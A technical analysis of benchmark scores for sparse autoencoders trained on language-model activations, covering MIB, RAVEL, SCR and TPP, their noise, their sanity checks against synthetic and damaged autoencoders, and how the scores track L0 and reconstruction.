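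The test of one pair of sums, 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, runs as follows:

1. Work out the base in the causal model. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the carry is 1, the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42.
2. Work out the source. Since 0 + 7 = 7, the carry is 0, and the answer is 77.
3. Put the source's carry into the base calculation and leave everything else alone. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the predicted answer is 32.
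4. Run the language model on 17 + 25, replace the chosen features with their values from the run on 30 + 47, and read its answer.

If the language model also answers 32, the pair counts as a success. If it still answers 42, the swap has not changed the carry the model uses. An answer of 77 would suggest that the features hold the whole sum.

Write $b$ for the base, $c$ for the source, $X$ for the variable and $\Pi$ for the chosen features. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the causal model's output and $\mathcal{N}$ the language model's. Over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, the score is the share on which the two outputs agree:

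$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow c}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)\big]$$

Mueller and colleagues leave out pairs on which the language model gets either original question wrong. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) ran a public competition based on MIB, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, and also restricted the competition to tasks on which a model is at least 75% accurate.

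The choice of pairs affects what a score means. Half of MIB's addition pairs are random, and the rest resemble 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, where the tens digits match but the carry differs. Replacing the carry in 17 + 75 with the carry from 11 + 71 changes the answer from 92 to 82. But 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71, so an edit that copied the entire activation could pass. Such an edit can be detected only on the random pairs. An edit that does nothing scores roughly 0.25, because it is correct on about half of the random pairs, where the two sums often have the same carry, and on none of the others.

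The same pair of multiple-choice questions can test two variables. For example, the base question might label its options A, B, C and D, with D correct, while the source question labels them E, Z, F and L, with the third option, F, correct. Replacing the base's value for the answer's position with the source's should make the model say C, the third label in the base question. Replacing the value for the answer's label instead should make it say F. Features that combine position and label cannot pass both tests.

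MIB also includes RAVEL as a task. The causal model has one variable for each of a city's country, continent and language, and another for which of these attributes the prompt is about. It predicts that swapping the country won't change the output when the prompt is about language. MIB balances the prompts so that half are about the swapped attribute. The accuracy figure therefore combines cause and isolation, and an intervention that changes nothing again scores about 0.5.

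A low score on MIB's addition task could mean that the SAE doesn't separate the carry from the rest of the sum, or that the language model adds in some other way and has no carry to find. Mueller and colleagues raise the second possibility after every method they tried gave weak results on addition. If directions trained for the task pass the test at a layer where the SAE fails, the carry is present there and the SAE has failed to separate it.

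### How the four scores differ

| Score | What the experimenter reads | What happens to the latents | Whether side effects count | Who chooses the latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL in SAEBench | The language model's answer | Swapped with values from another input | Yes, changes to other attributes are half the score | A mask trained on 7,000 labelled edits |
| SCR | A biased probe | Deleted | Only damage to the concept the probe should detect | A ranking by attribution to a probe for the unwanted cue, up to a fixed budget |
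| TPP | One probe per class | Deleted | Yes, damage to the other classes' probes | A ranking by attribution to the class's own probe, up to a fixed budget |
| MIB | The language model's answer | Swapped with values from another input | Yes, if they make the answer differ from the causal model's prediction | The researcher; for SAEs, a mask trained on the task |

The last column helps explain how an SAE can do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose an SAE spreads "country" over 60 latents and "female" over another 60. RAVEL's mask can select all 60 "country" latents, and the score will be high if they affect nothing else. With a budget of 20, SCR leaves at least 40 of the "female" latents in place, and the probe still uses them.

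Chanin's results for the two Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 contain a real case. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Score | 16k latents | 65k latents |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| SCR, 100 deletions | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| TPP, 10 deletions | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| TPP, 500 deletions | 0.400 | 0.345 |

The larger SAE scores slightly higher on RAVEL, but with 10 deletions it removes 17% of the gender or sentiment bias, against 29% for the smaller one. With 100 deletions the gap shrinks to 0.017, about the size of the variation between runs. This is consistent with the larger dictionary spreading the unwanted cue over more latents. The TPP results fit that explanation less well, because the smaller SAE still scores higher with 500 deletions. The smaller SAE's higher SCR and TPP scores also do not prove that it separates concepts better, because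 Chanin found enough problems with both metrics to advise against using either.

An SAE could also score poorly on the RAVEL-style test but well on SCR. Poor reconstruction lowered the Bloom SAE's score on the RAVEL-style test, but SCR would start from an intact activation. If the same SAE had a few clean latents for gender, it could score well on SCR even with the parts of the activation that hold facts about cities missing from its reconstruction.

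## Whether the scores can tell a good autoencoder from a bad one

Chanin's advice against SCR and TPP comes from an audit of SAEBench that also covered RAVEL. Chanin checked whether each score stays the same when only the random seed changes, rises as an SAE trains, separates SAEs by more than its own noise, and agrees with the truth on artificial data. RAVEL did best of the three, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs whose directions stay fairly close to random values can score as high on RAVEL as fully trained ones.

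### Noise from the scoring run

Scoring an SAE involves random choices, which the evaluation seed determines. Chanin scored the 65k Gemma Scope SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only this seed and recomputing the activations each time. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise from the test.

| Score | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
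| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 deletions | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 deletions | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 deletions | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when two SAEs get one scoring run each. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score from a single run. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √2 σ, because their variances add. If Chanin knew σ exactly, a difference above 1.96 × √2 σ ≈ 2.77σ would be reliable, because two equally good SAEs would differ by more than that only 5% of the time.

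Five runs give only an estimate of σ, written *s*. This extra uncertainty calls for Student's t distribution with 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, whose cut-off is 2.776 instead of 1.96. The threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For SCR with 10 deletions, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.008 ≈ 0.031. For TPP with 50 deletions, the threshold is almost as large as the score, so a second SAE would have to score nearly twice as high for a single run of each to show a difference.

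The RAVEL score varies much less than the cause and isolation scores it averages. Cause has a standard deviation of 0.019 and isolation 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of ½√(0.019² + 0.018²) ≈ 0.013, but Chanin measured 0.001. The errors must therefore almost cancel, with cause rising when isolation falls. A likely reason is that some seeds produce a slightly larger mask, which changes more of the target answers but also disturbs more of the others. A shift of a few hundredths in cause alone therefore means little.

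The threshold of 0.004 is specific to this SAE. For the 16k SAE on the same layer, the standard deviation of the RAVEL score was 0.003, which gives a threshold of 0.012. The noise estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only five runs, and the true σ could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times *s*. Chanin recommends recomputing the threshold for each SAE, and 0.01 is a safer round figure for RAVEL than 0.004.

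Chanin repeated the SCR and TPP runs on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B and found broadly similar noise. The main exception was SCR with 500 deletions on GPT-2 small, where the standard deviation was 27% of the mean. For the 16k Gemma SAE, five of Chanin's six average SCR and TPP scores were within 0.012 of the SAEBench team's published results, and the sixth, SCR with 500 deletions, was 0.042 lower.

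These thresholds account only for the noise in scoring a finished SAE. Retraining the same design from different starting weights produces a different SAE, whose score may differ by much more.

### What happens to the scores during training

Chanin trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of 50 and another of each at 100. Chanin scored snapshots of each SAE over the 1.5 billion tokens of training.

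RAVEL rose throughout training for all four SAEs. With 10 deletions, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 50 and by 0.033 for the one with an L0 of 100, but it did not fall for the Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin fitted these slopes to the last 1.4 billion tokens, so the steeper slope means a total drop of about 0.09, three times the threshold for scoring noise. With 50 or more deletions, SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs.

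Chanin's conclusion that at large budgets the scores wrongly rate an untrained SAE above a trained one goes slightly too far. The slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, so they measure the change from briefly trained SAEs to fully trained ones, and an SAE with random weights scores about zero on SCR with 10 deletions. Disentanglement may also really get worse during training. Absorption, for example, can lower the training loss while making concepts harder to edit separately. A falling score is a warning sign, but only a test with known answers can show whether the score is wrong.

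Chanin also measured how clearly each score separated the four SAEs, dividing the spread between their average scores by the variation between snapshots of the same SAE. The ratio was 2.6 for RAVEL, but 1.0 or less for cause and isolation on their own. It was between 3.5 and 3.9 for SCR with up to 20 deletions, and 14.2 for explained variance. SCR with few deletions therefore separated these SAEs more clearly than RAVEL did, but this is useful only if it also ranks them correctly.

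These four SAEs were deliberately very different from one another. Researchers more often compare small changes to one design, so Chanin trained a second set of four Matryoshka variants. They differed only in how many nested prefixes each training step used, from one to four. Chanin trained every variant from three training seeds, for 300 million tokens each, and split the variation in each score into three parts:

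- $V_{\mathrm{variant}}$, the variance between the averages of the four variants
- $V_{\mathrm{seed}}$, the variance between training seeds of the same variant
- $V_{\mathrm{snap}}$, the variance between snapshots of the same training run.

The variant's share of the total is

$$\frac{V_{\mathrm{variant}}}{V_{\mathrm{variant}} + V_{\mathrm{seed}} + V_{\mathrm{snap}}}$$

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
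|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| RAVEL, cause only | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| SCR, 10 deletions | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| SCR, 20 deletions | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, 10 deletions | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| TPP, 500 deletions | 5% | 1% | 94% |

In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one trial in 1,000. RAVEL is the only disentanglement score for which that share is above 20%, but the training seed affected the score as much as the variant did. Two different variants ranked first across the three seeds, and the average rank correlation between seeds was only +0.20, on a scale where +1 means identical orderings, 0 unrelated ones and −1 reversed ones. A researcher who trained each variant once and picked the one with the highest RAVEL score would have been choosing largely by luck.

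With 10 deletions, a different variant scores highest for each of the three seeds, on both SCR and TPP. This is weak evidence on its own, since three random picks from four variants would all differ with probability (4 × 3 × 2) / 4³ = 0.375. The variance shares are stronger evidence.

The scores may be too noisy to tell the four variants apart, or the variants may be about equally good at separating concepts. These results are not enough to decide between the two explanations. The reconstruction measures ranked the variants identically for every seed, but variants can differ consistently in reconstruction without differing in disentanglement. Part of the snapshot share also reflects real improvement, because the SAEs were still training. Either way, one training run per variant is too few to rank similar SAEs.

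### Tests against known answers

In a real language model, nobody knows which concepts are present or where their directions lie. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, get around this by generating artificial activations from features they define themselves. They draw 16,384 unit directions $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions and compute each activation as

$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

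where $c_i$ is the strength of feature *i*, which is zero for most features in any one sample, and *b* is a constant offset. On average about 34 features are active. The directions overlap a little, as superposition requires: the average cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15.

The data also contain the kind of hierarchy that causes absorption. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can be active only when its parent is, and only one sibling can be active at a time. For example, "India" and "Japan" might be siblings under "Asia". Some features are far more common than others. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, far fewer than there are features, because an SAE for a real language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has concepts.

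With the true features at hand, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can measure quality directly. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing that gives the best total match, and averages the cosine between the paired directions:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i \rvert$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of latent *j*, *L* is the number of latents and *N* is the number of features. A second measure, F1, measures how reliably a latent fires when, and only when, its feature is present. A perfect score is 1.

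No design recovered the features fully. The best, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while simple supervised classifiers averaged 0.974 on the most common features. Good reconstruction was also a poor indicator of feature recovery. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but matched the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, these SAEs explained even more variance and matched the features less well.

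For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, using five designs at seven L0 values, and built artificial versions of SCR and TPP. The SCR version uses features from different trees as the target and the misleading cue, and the TPP version uses four sibling features as the classes. As a control, Chanin repeated TPP with rare features that the SAEs probably had no room to learn. A good score should rise with SAE quality for the learned features but not for the control features.

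The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC:

| Score | 10 deletions | 100 deletions | 500 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, features within the SAE's capacity | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, control features | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

Better SAEs tended to get higher SCR scores with up to 20 deletions, but lower scores with 50 or 500. TPP correlates positively with MCC at large budgets, but more strongly for the control features, so it seems to measure something other than how well the SAE represents the concepts in question. TPP also correlates negatively with F1 at all three budgets.

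Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary, whose latents are the 4,096 most common true features with exactly the right activations. Even with 10 deletions, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A plausible reason is that SCR deletes a fixed number of latents. The perfect dictionary represents the cue in a single latent, so deleting ten also removes nine others, which may carry information the probe needs. In a messier dictionary that spreads the cue over ten latents, all ten deletions help remove the cue. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative as the number of deletions grows.

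SCR's agreement with the truth also depends on the artificial data. When Chanin changed how often features fire or how much their strength varies, the correlation at 10 deletions ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each version of the data had only five trained SAEs and one seed for drawing the tasks, so the individual correlations are rough.

Artificial data are limited because real concepts may not all be single directions, and nobody knows how much overlap or hierarchy the data should have. Not every score failed the audit, though. Sparse probing, in which a classifier recognises a concept from a few latents, correlated with MCC at between +0.49 and +0.87 when Chanin had the classifier use 16 latents to detect features the SAEs could learn.

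Chanin could not test RAVEL in this way, because RAVEL needs a language model that answers questions about cities. RAVEL scores have low noise and rise during training, which is encouraging, but no test against known answers shows that a higher score means a better dictionary.

### Deliberately damaged autoencoders

Another way to check a score is to break an SAE and see whether the score drops. Chanin damaged the 16k Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. The first version shuffles the decoder's directions among the latents, so each latent fires on the same tokens as before but adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction. For example, the "Asia" latent might add the direction for "verb in the past tense". The second version has random weights throughout, with a threshold that keeps its L0 at the original value of about 125.

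| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| TPP, 10 deletions | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |

The figures are averages and standard deviations over three scoring runs. RAVEL fell by about 0.41, a hundred times its noise. SCR fell to zero, the score for deleting nothing. Chanin counts TPP as passing too, but its drop of about 0.04 is only one and a half times the standard deviation of the original score. Some other SAEBench tests did not detect the shuffled decoder. Sparse probing scored 0.858 for the original and 0.857 for the shuffled version, because it depends only on when latents fire, not on their directions.

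RAVEL's score of 0.29 is well below the 0.5 for an edit that does nothing. Cause and isolation total only 0.58, so many of the answers that should have stayed the same were wrong. With a shuffled decoder, the output that RAVEL feeds into the language model no longer represents the city, whatever the mask selects. The drop therefore shows that RAVEL detects a ruined reconstruction, which explained variance would also detect. It is weaker evidence that RAVEL can detect an SAE that reconstructs well from the wrong directions.

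### Autoencoders with directions close to random

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data they made from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. SAEs could likewise reconstruct a language model's activations well without finding its true features.

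Results on artificial data also depend on how researchers train and measure the SAEs. When Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka matched the true features worst, but it had done best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. The two teams used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery.

For the tests on a real model, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens. Alongside normal SAEs they trained versions with restrictions on what training could change:

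- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and training adjusts only the rest of the SAE.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights for deciding what each latent responds to, while training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The limit of 0.8 is based on the training run of a JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had moved little from their random starting points.

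The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160, with averages and standard deviations over three seeds:

| Version | Explained variance | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform random directions | 0.430 | 0.562 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen decoder, random directions that follow the spread of the data | 0.570 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
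| Frozen encoder, uniform random weights | 0.475 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored as well as the fully trained one, and the two JumpReLU versions also scored about the same, at 0.739 and 0.722. Fully frozen BatchTopK decoders scored between 0.57 and 0.62 across several L0 values, with one seed each. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good RAVEL score cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

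The match is less certain than the averages suggest. With standard deviations of 0.049 and 0.038 over three runs each, the standard error of the difference is √((0.049² + 0.038²) / 3) ≈ 0.036. If the runs are independent, a 95% interval extends about 0.10 on either side of the observed gap of 0.008, so the soft-frozen SAE could be nearly 0.1 worse than the fully trained one or slightly more than 0.1 better. The data show no sign of a difference, but there were too few runs to detect a moderate one.

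The paper's headline comparison also uses whichever restricted version scored best on each test. The RAVEL score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The sparse probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 on that test. The fully trained SAE scored significantly higher in 20 of 30 comparisons across all the models and layers tested, including one layer where even it scored only about 0.51 on RAVEL.

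"Close to random" also needs care. A soft-frozen direction at the 0.8 limit has the form

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *r* is its random start and *u* is a unit direction at right angles to *r*, which training can choose freely. The latent can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that training picked out. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02, so 0.6 is nearly thirty times what chance would give. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within the 0.8 limit of a given concept. This means that no latent can point straight at the concept, but it does not stop a latent from pointing partly towards it.

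Tightening the limit reduces the learned part but does not remove it. Even at 0.95, a latent can have a cosine of 0.31 with a chosen direction. The RAVEL score was 0.712 at a limit of 0.90 and 0.681 at 0.95, where explained variance fell to 0.691. These results show that RAVEL scores can stay high when no latent points cleanly at a concept. Fully frozen decoders score much lower, however, which suggests that the directions still matter.

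### How both findings can hold

Chanin's random SAE scored 0.29, and the frozen decoders of Korznikov and colleagues scored almost twice that, although both use random decoder directions. The difference is that Chanin gave the whole SAE random weights and adjusted only a threshold, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained the encoder while keeping the decoder directions fixed. A trained encoder can combine random directions into a usable reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it learns which directions to add together for each activation, but they do not claim to have confirmed this.

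To score well on RAVEL, an SAE therefore seems to need a reconstruction that keeps the facts about the city, and latents structured enough for a mask to change one fact without changing the others. A broken SAE fails the first requirement, but a soft-frozen SAE can meet both without having a clean latent for any concept.

The mask may make this possible. Suppose that copying latent A from Tokyo to Paris pushes the activation one unit towards the new country and half a unit towards the new language. Copying latent B also pushes it one unit towards the new country, but half a unit away from the new language. Neither latent represents country alone, but copying both moves the activation two units towards the new country and leaves the language unchanged. Because the mask's size is not limited, training can find combinations of latents whose side effects cancel.

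Results from sparse probing, which limits the number of latents, give some support for this explanation. With a classifier restricted to the five most relevant latents, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE reached an accuracy of 0.849 and the soft-frozen one reached 0.723. On RAVEL, where the mask can use any number of latents, the same two SAEs scored 0.720 and 0.728. The comparison is imperfect because sparse probing tests recognition of a concept, while RAVEL tests editing. Scoring both SAEs on RAVEL with masks of at most five or ten latents would be a more direct check.

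The mask cannot be the whole explanation, because SAEs with a fully frozen decoder score about 0.16 lower even though their mask is just as unconstrained. These SAEs also reconstruct much worse, so it is unclear from these results how much of the gap comes from lost information and how much from directions that no mask can separate.

### How large a difference has to be

RAVEL deserves the most weight in the comparisons that follow. A gap of 0.01 is usually enough to show that two particular SAEs score differently, but not that one design, width or sparsity level is better than another, because retraining the same SAEs could reverse the order.

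The results of Korznikov and colleagues suggest how large a gap in scores is needed to conclude that one design is better than another. If the standard deviation between training runs is 0.049, two runs of equally good designs will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 0.049 ≈ 0.14 in 95% of cases. A comparison with only one SAE per design therefore needs a gap larger than 0.14. This estimate comes from three runs at a single L0, so it is only a rough guide.

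Published comparisons usually cover several SAEs per design, which makes smaller differences detectable. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six L0 values for every design and width. If the noise in the six scores is independent, a gap between two designs' averages needs to be only about 0.14 / √6 ≈ 0.06 to stand out from the noise. A consistent order is also evidence, because if two designs were equally good, one would score higher at all six L0 values only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03).

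SCR with 10 or 20 deletions can support a pattern that RAVEL also shows, but it is weak evidence alone. Gaps below about 0.03 are within the noise of a single scoring run, and the training seed adds more noise. SCR with 50 or more deletions and TPP with any number of deletions should carry almost no weight. The MIB score is not part of SAEBench, so Chanin's audit did not cover it.

Because poor reconstruction alone can lower a RAVEL score, it is best to read the score next to explained variance.

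Like RAVEL scores, SCR scores from different versions of the test are not comparable. To save computing time, Chanin ran SCR for the damaged SAEs on only the biographies, without the product reviews. With 10 deletions, the undamaged 16k SAE scored 0.208 in that version and 0.287 in the full one. This difference of 0.079 for the same SAE is more than twice the threshold for SCR.

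## Whether the scores follow sparsity and reconstruction

Most published evidence on how the scores vary comes from the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench. They varied only the design, the width and the L0, so the suite is well suited to studying the effect of each.

### The SAEBench suite

The suite covers seven designs: ReLU, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, p-annealing and Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues trained each one on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k and with target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. A complete grid would have 7 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 252 SAEs, and they report over 200.

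Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same batch size and learning rate. A penalty controls L0 in ReLU, gated, JumpReLU and p-annealing SAEs, so they can miss their L0 target, and comparisons "at equal L0" are approximate for them. The suite seems to have only one SAE for each combination of settings, so it can't be used on its own to measure noise from the training seed.

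The results for Pythia-160M look quite different on SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues think a model this small represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the tests to work, and they base their conclusions on Gemma-2-2B, mostly at 65k latents. The results below are also for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B unless another model is named.

### How each score changes with L0

RAVEL scores rise with L0, and the highest in the suite come from SAEs with an L0 above 400. The trend is even stronger for TPP. SCR scores are highest at moderate L0. Karvonen and colleagues did not expect the RAVEL and TPP results, since such L0 values are well above the usual range.

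The Gemma Scope SAEs, which use the JumpReLU design, show the RAVEL trend in more detail. Vafaii and colleagues scored 34 of them at six widths from 16k to 524k. Within each width, every step up in L0 raised the RAVEL score, 28 steps out of 28. These are the results at 16k:

| L0 | Cause | Isolation | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.512 | 0.686 | 0.599 |
| 41 | 0.616 | 0.713 | 0.664 |
| 82 | 0.649 | 0.743 | 0.696 |
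| 176 | 0.651 | 0.790 | 0.721 |
| 445 | 0.721 | 0.777 | 0.749 |

The gains shrink as L0 grows. Raising L0 from 22 to 41 adds 0.065, while raising it from 176 to 445 adds only 0.028, even though the second increase is proportionally larger. Cause and isolation both improve over the whole range, so the extra active latents help both to change the target answer and to keep the others unchanged.

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 50 million tokens each, at two L0 values per design and width. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on RAVEL at an L0 of 400 at all four widths. BatchTopK SAEs scored best at 400 with 16k latents, 800 with 65k, 600 with 131k and 800 with 524k. Each of these L0 values is only the better of the two tested. For Matryoshka SAEs, 400 was the higher value wherever both are known, so their best L0 could be above 400.

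Each SAE was trained with five seeds, which makes small differences meaningful. At 16k, raising a Matryoshka SAE's L0 from 200 to 400 increased the score from 0.718 to 0.731, a gain of almost six standard errors. At 65k, BatchTopK's curve is close to flat between L0 400 and 800, where the score rose by only 0.005, about two standard errors.

The standard deviation across training seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.009 in these experiments. Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.049 for a BatchTopK SAE with three seeds. The two teams used different L0 values, training lengths and preprocessing, and it is unclear which of these explains the gap. If the lower figures are typical, a difference of about 0.025 on RAVEL (1.96 × √2 × 0.009) is enough to distinguish two individual SAEs, and the threshold of 0.14 derived from the higher figure is too strict.

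The most useful published numbers for SCR and TPP come from a study of how much training data an SAE needs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs and ran the SAEBench tests on all of them. The table shows the results for their ReLU SAEs with 16k latents, trained on 500 million tokens. SCR and TPP use 20 deletions.

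| L0 | Loss recovered | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.964 | 0.484 | 0.207 | 0.010 |
| 163 | 0.977 | 0.521 | 0.273 | 0.017 |
| 271 | 0.984 | 0.554 | 0.283 | 0.021 |
| 564 | 0.990 | 0.594 | 0.277 | 0.027 |
| 914 | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.261 | 0.030 |
| 1,290 | 0.995 | 0.641 | 0.268 | 0.030 |

RAVEL and TPP scores rise with L0 across the whole range. SCR peaks at an L0 of 271, though its values from 163 upwards differ by less than the noise of a single scoring run. The other three designs seem to reach their SCR peak at a lower L0. When Ghosh and colleagues doubled L0 from about 80 to about 160, SCR fell or stayed the same in all six pairs of SAEs. Only two drops were larger than 0.03, both at a width of 65k. SCR fell from 0.261 to 0.202 for BatchTopK and from 0.433 to 0.352 for Matryoshka.

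The TPP trend does not hold on other language models. On Qwen3-8B, the same study has six ReLU SAEs with 65k latents, and their order is exactly reversed. TPP rises from 0.066 at an L0 of 2,004 to 0.211 at an L0 of 112. On Pythia-160M, it doubles from 0.016 to 0.032 as L0 falls from 1,550 to 408. TPP therefore does not generally increase with L0, which is one more reason to give it little weight.

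These trends do not show that a high L0 makes a better SAE. With an L0 of 640, an SAE describes each activation with 640 numbers, more than a quarter of the 2,304 in the original activation. The latents also become harder to interpret as L0 rises. In one SAEBench test, a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict which texts activate it. For the ReLU SAEs in the table, the language model's accuracy was 85% at an L0 of 84 but 71% at 1,290. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise, although this lowers the RAVEL score somewhat.

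Absolute RAVEL scores also differ between the two studies, so only comparisons within one study are safe. A JumpReLU SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of 83 scored 0.572 in Ghosh and colleagues' study, while the Gemma Scope SAE with the same design, width and layer and an L0 of 82 scored 0.696. Gemma Scope's SAE had eight times as much training data, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues trained on 50 million tokens also scored above 0.7.

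### Merged concepts or lost information

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into one latent. With only 20 active latents to describe Paris, the SAE might use one for "French-speaking European capital". Copying Tokyo's value for that latent would change the country, the language and the continent together. With 400 active latents, the SAE could use a separate latent for each of these attributes.

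A simpler explanation is that a higher L0 improves reconstruction. Because RAVEL does not add the reconstruction error back, whatever the SAE leaves out is lost. If 20 latents do not capture the language of Paris, the model may get the language wrong even when the edit does not change those latents. The edit also cannot copy the country of Tokyo if the latents do not capture it.

Within one design, L0 and reconstruction rise together, so the two explanations predict the same trend. They come apart when designs differ in how well they reconstruct at a given L0. Among the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on the full 500 million tokens, some pairs match on one and differ on the other:

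| SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 65k | 81 | 0.990 | 0.584 |
| JumpReLU, 65k | 83 | 0.990 | 0.582 |
| Matryoshka, 16k | 159 | 0.990 | 0.610 |
| ReLU, 16k | 564 | 0.990 | 0.594 |
| BatchTopK, 16k | 160 | 0.992 | 0.619 |
| JumpReLU, 16k | 167 | 0.992 | 0.604 |
| ReLU, 16k | 163 | 0.977 | 0.521 |

The first four SAEs have the same loss recovered, and their RAVEL scores lie within 0.028 of one another even though their L0 varies by a factor of seven. The ReLU SAE in the last row has about the same L0 as three of the others but reconstructs much worse, and it scores at least 0.08 lower. RAVEL scores seem to follow reconstruction here, and L0 seems to matter mainly because it improves reconstruction.

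The full set of 24 Gemma SAEs points the same way. These are rank correlations computed from the published tables, with SCR and TPP again at 20 deletions:

| Score | With L0 | With loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | +0.60 | +0.93 |
| SCR | −0.53 | −0.18 |
| TPP | −0.37 | +0.20 |

The negative correlations between L0 and the two deletion scores mostly reflect which SAEs are in the set. Every SAE with an L0 above 170 is a ReLU SAE, and ReLU SAEs score poorly on both tests. In the other three designs, TPP rose in all six pairs when L0 doubled from 80 to 160.

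For RAVEL, a partial correlation can estimate how much each quantity contributes once the other is held constant. L0 and loss recovered correlate at 0.607 with each other. The partial correlation of RAVEL with loss recovered is then

$$\frac{0.934 - 0.596 \times 0.607}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.596^2)(1 - 0.607^2)}} \approx 0.90$$

Swapping the roles of L0 and loss recovered gives 0.10. Once reconstruction is accounted for, L0 has almost no relationship left with RAVEL.

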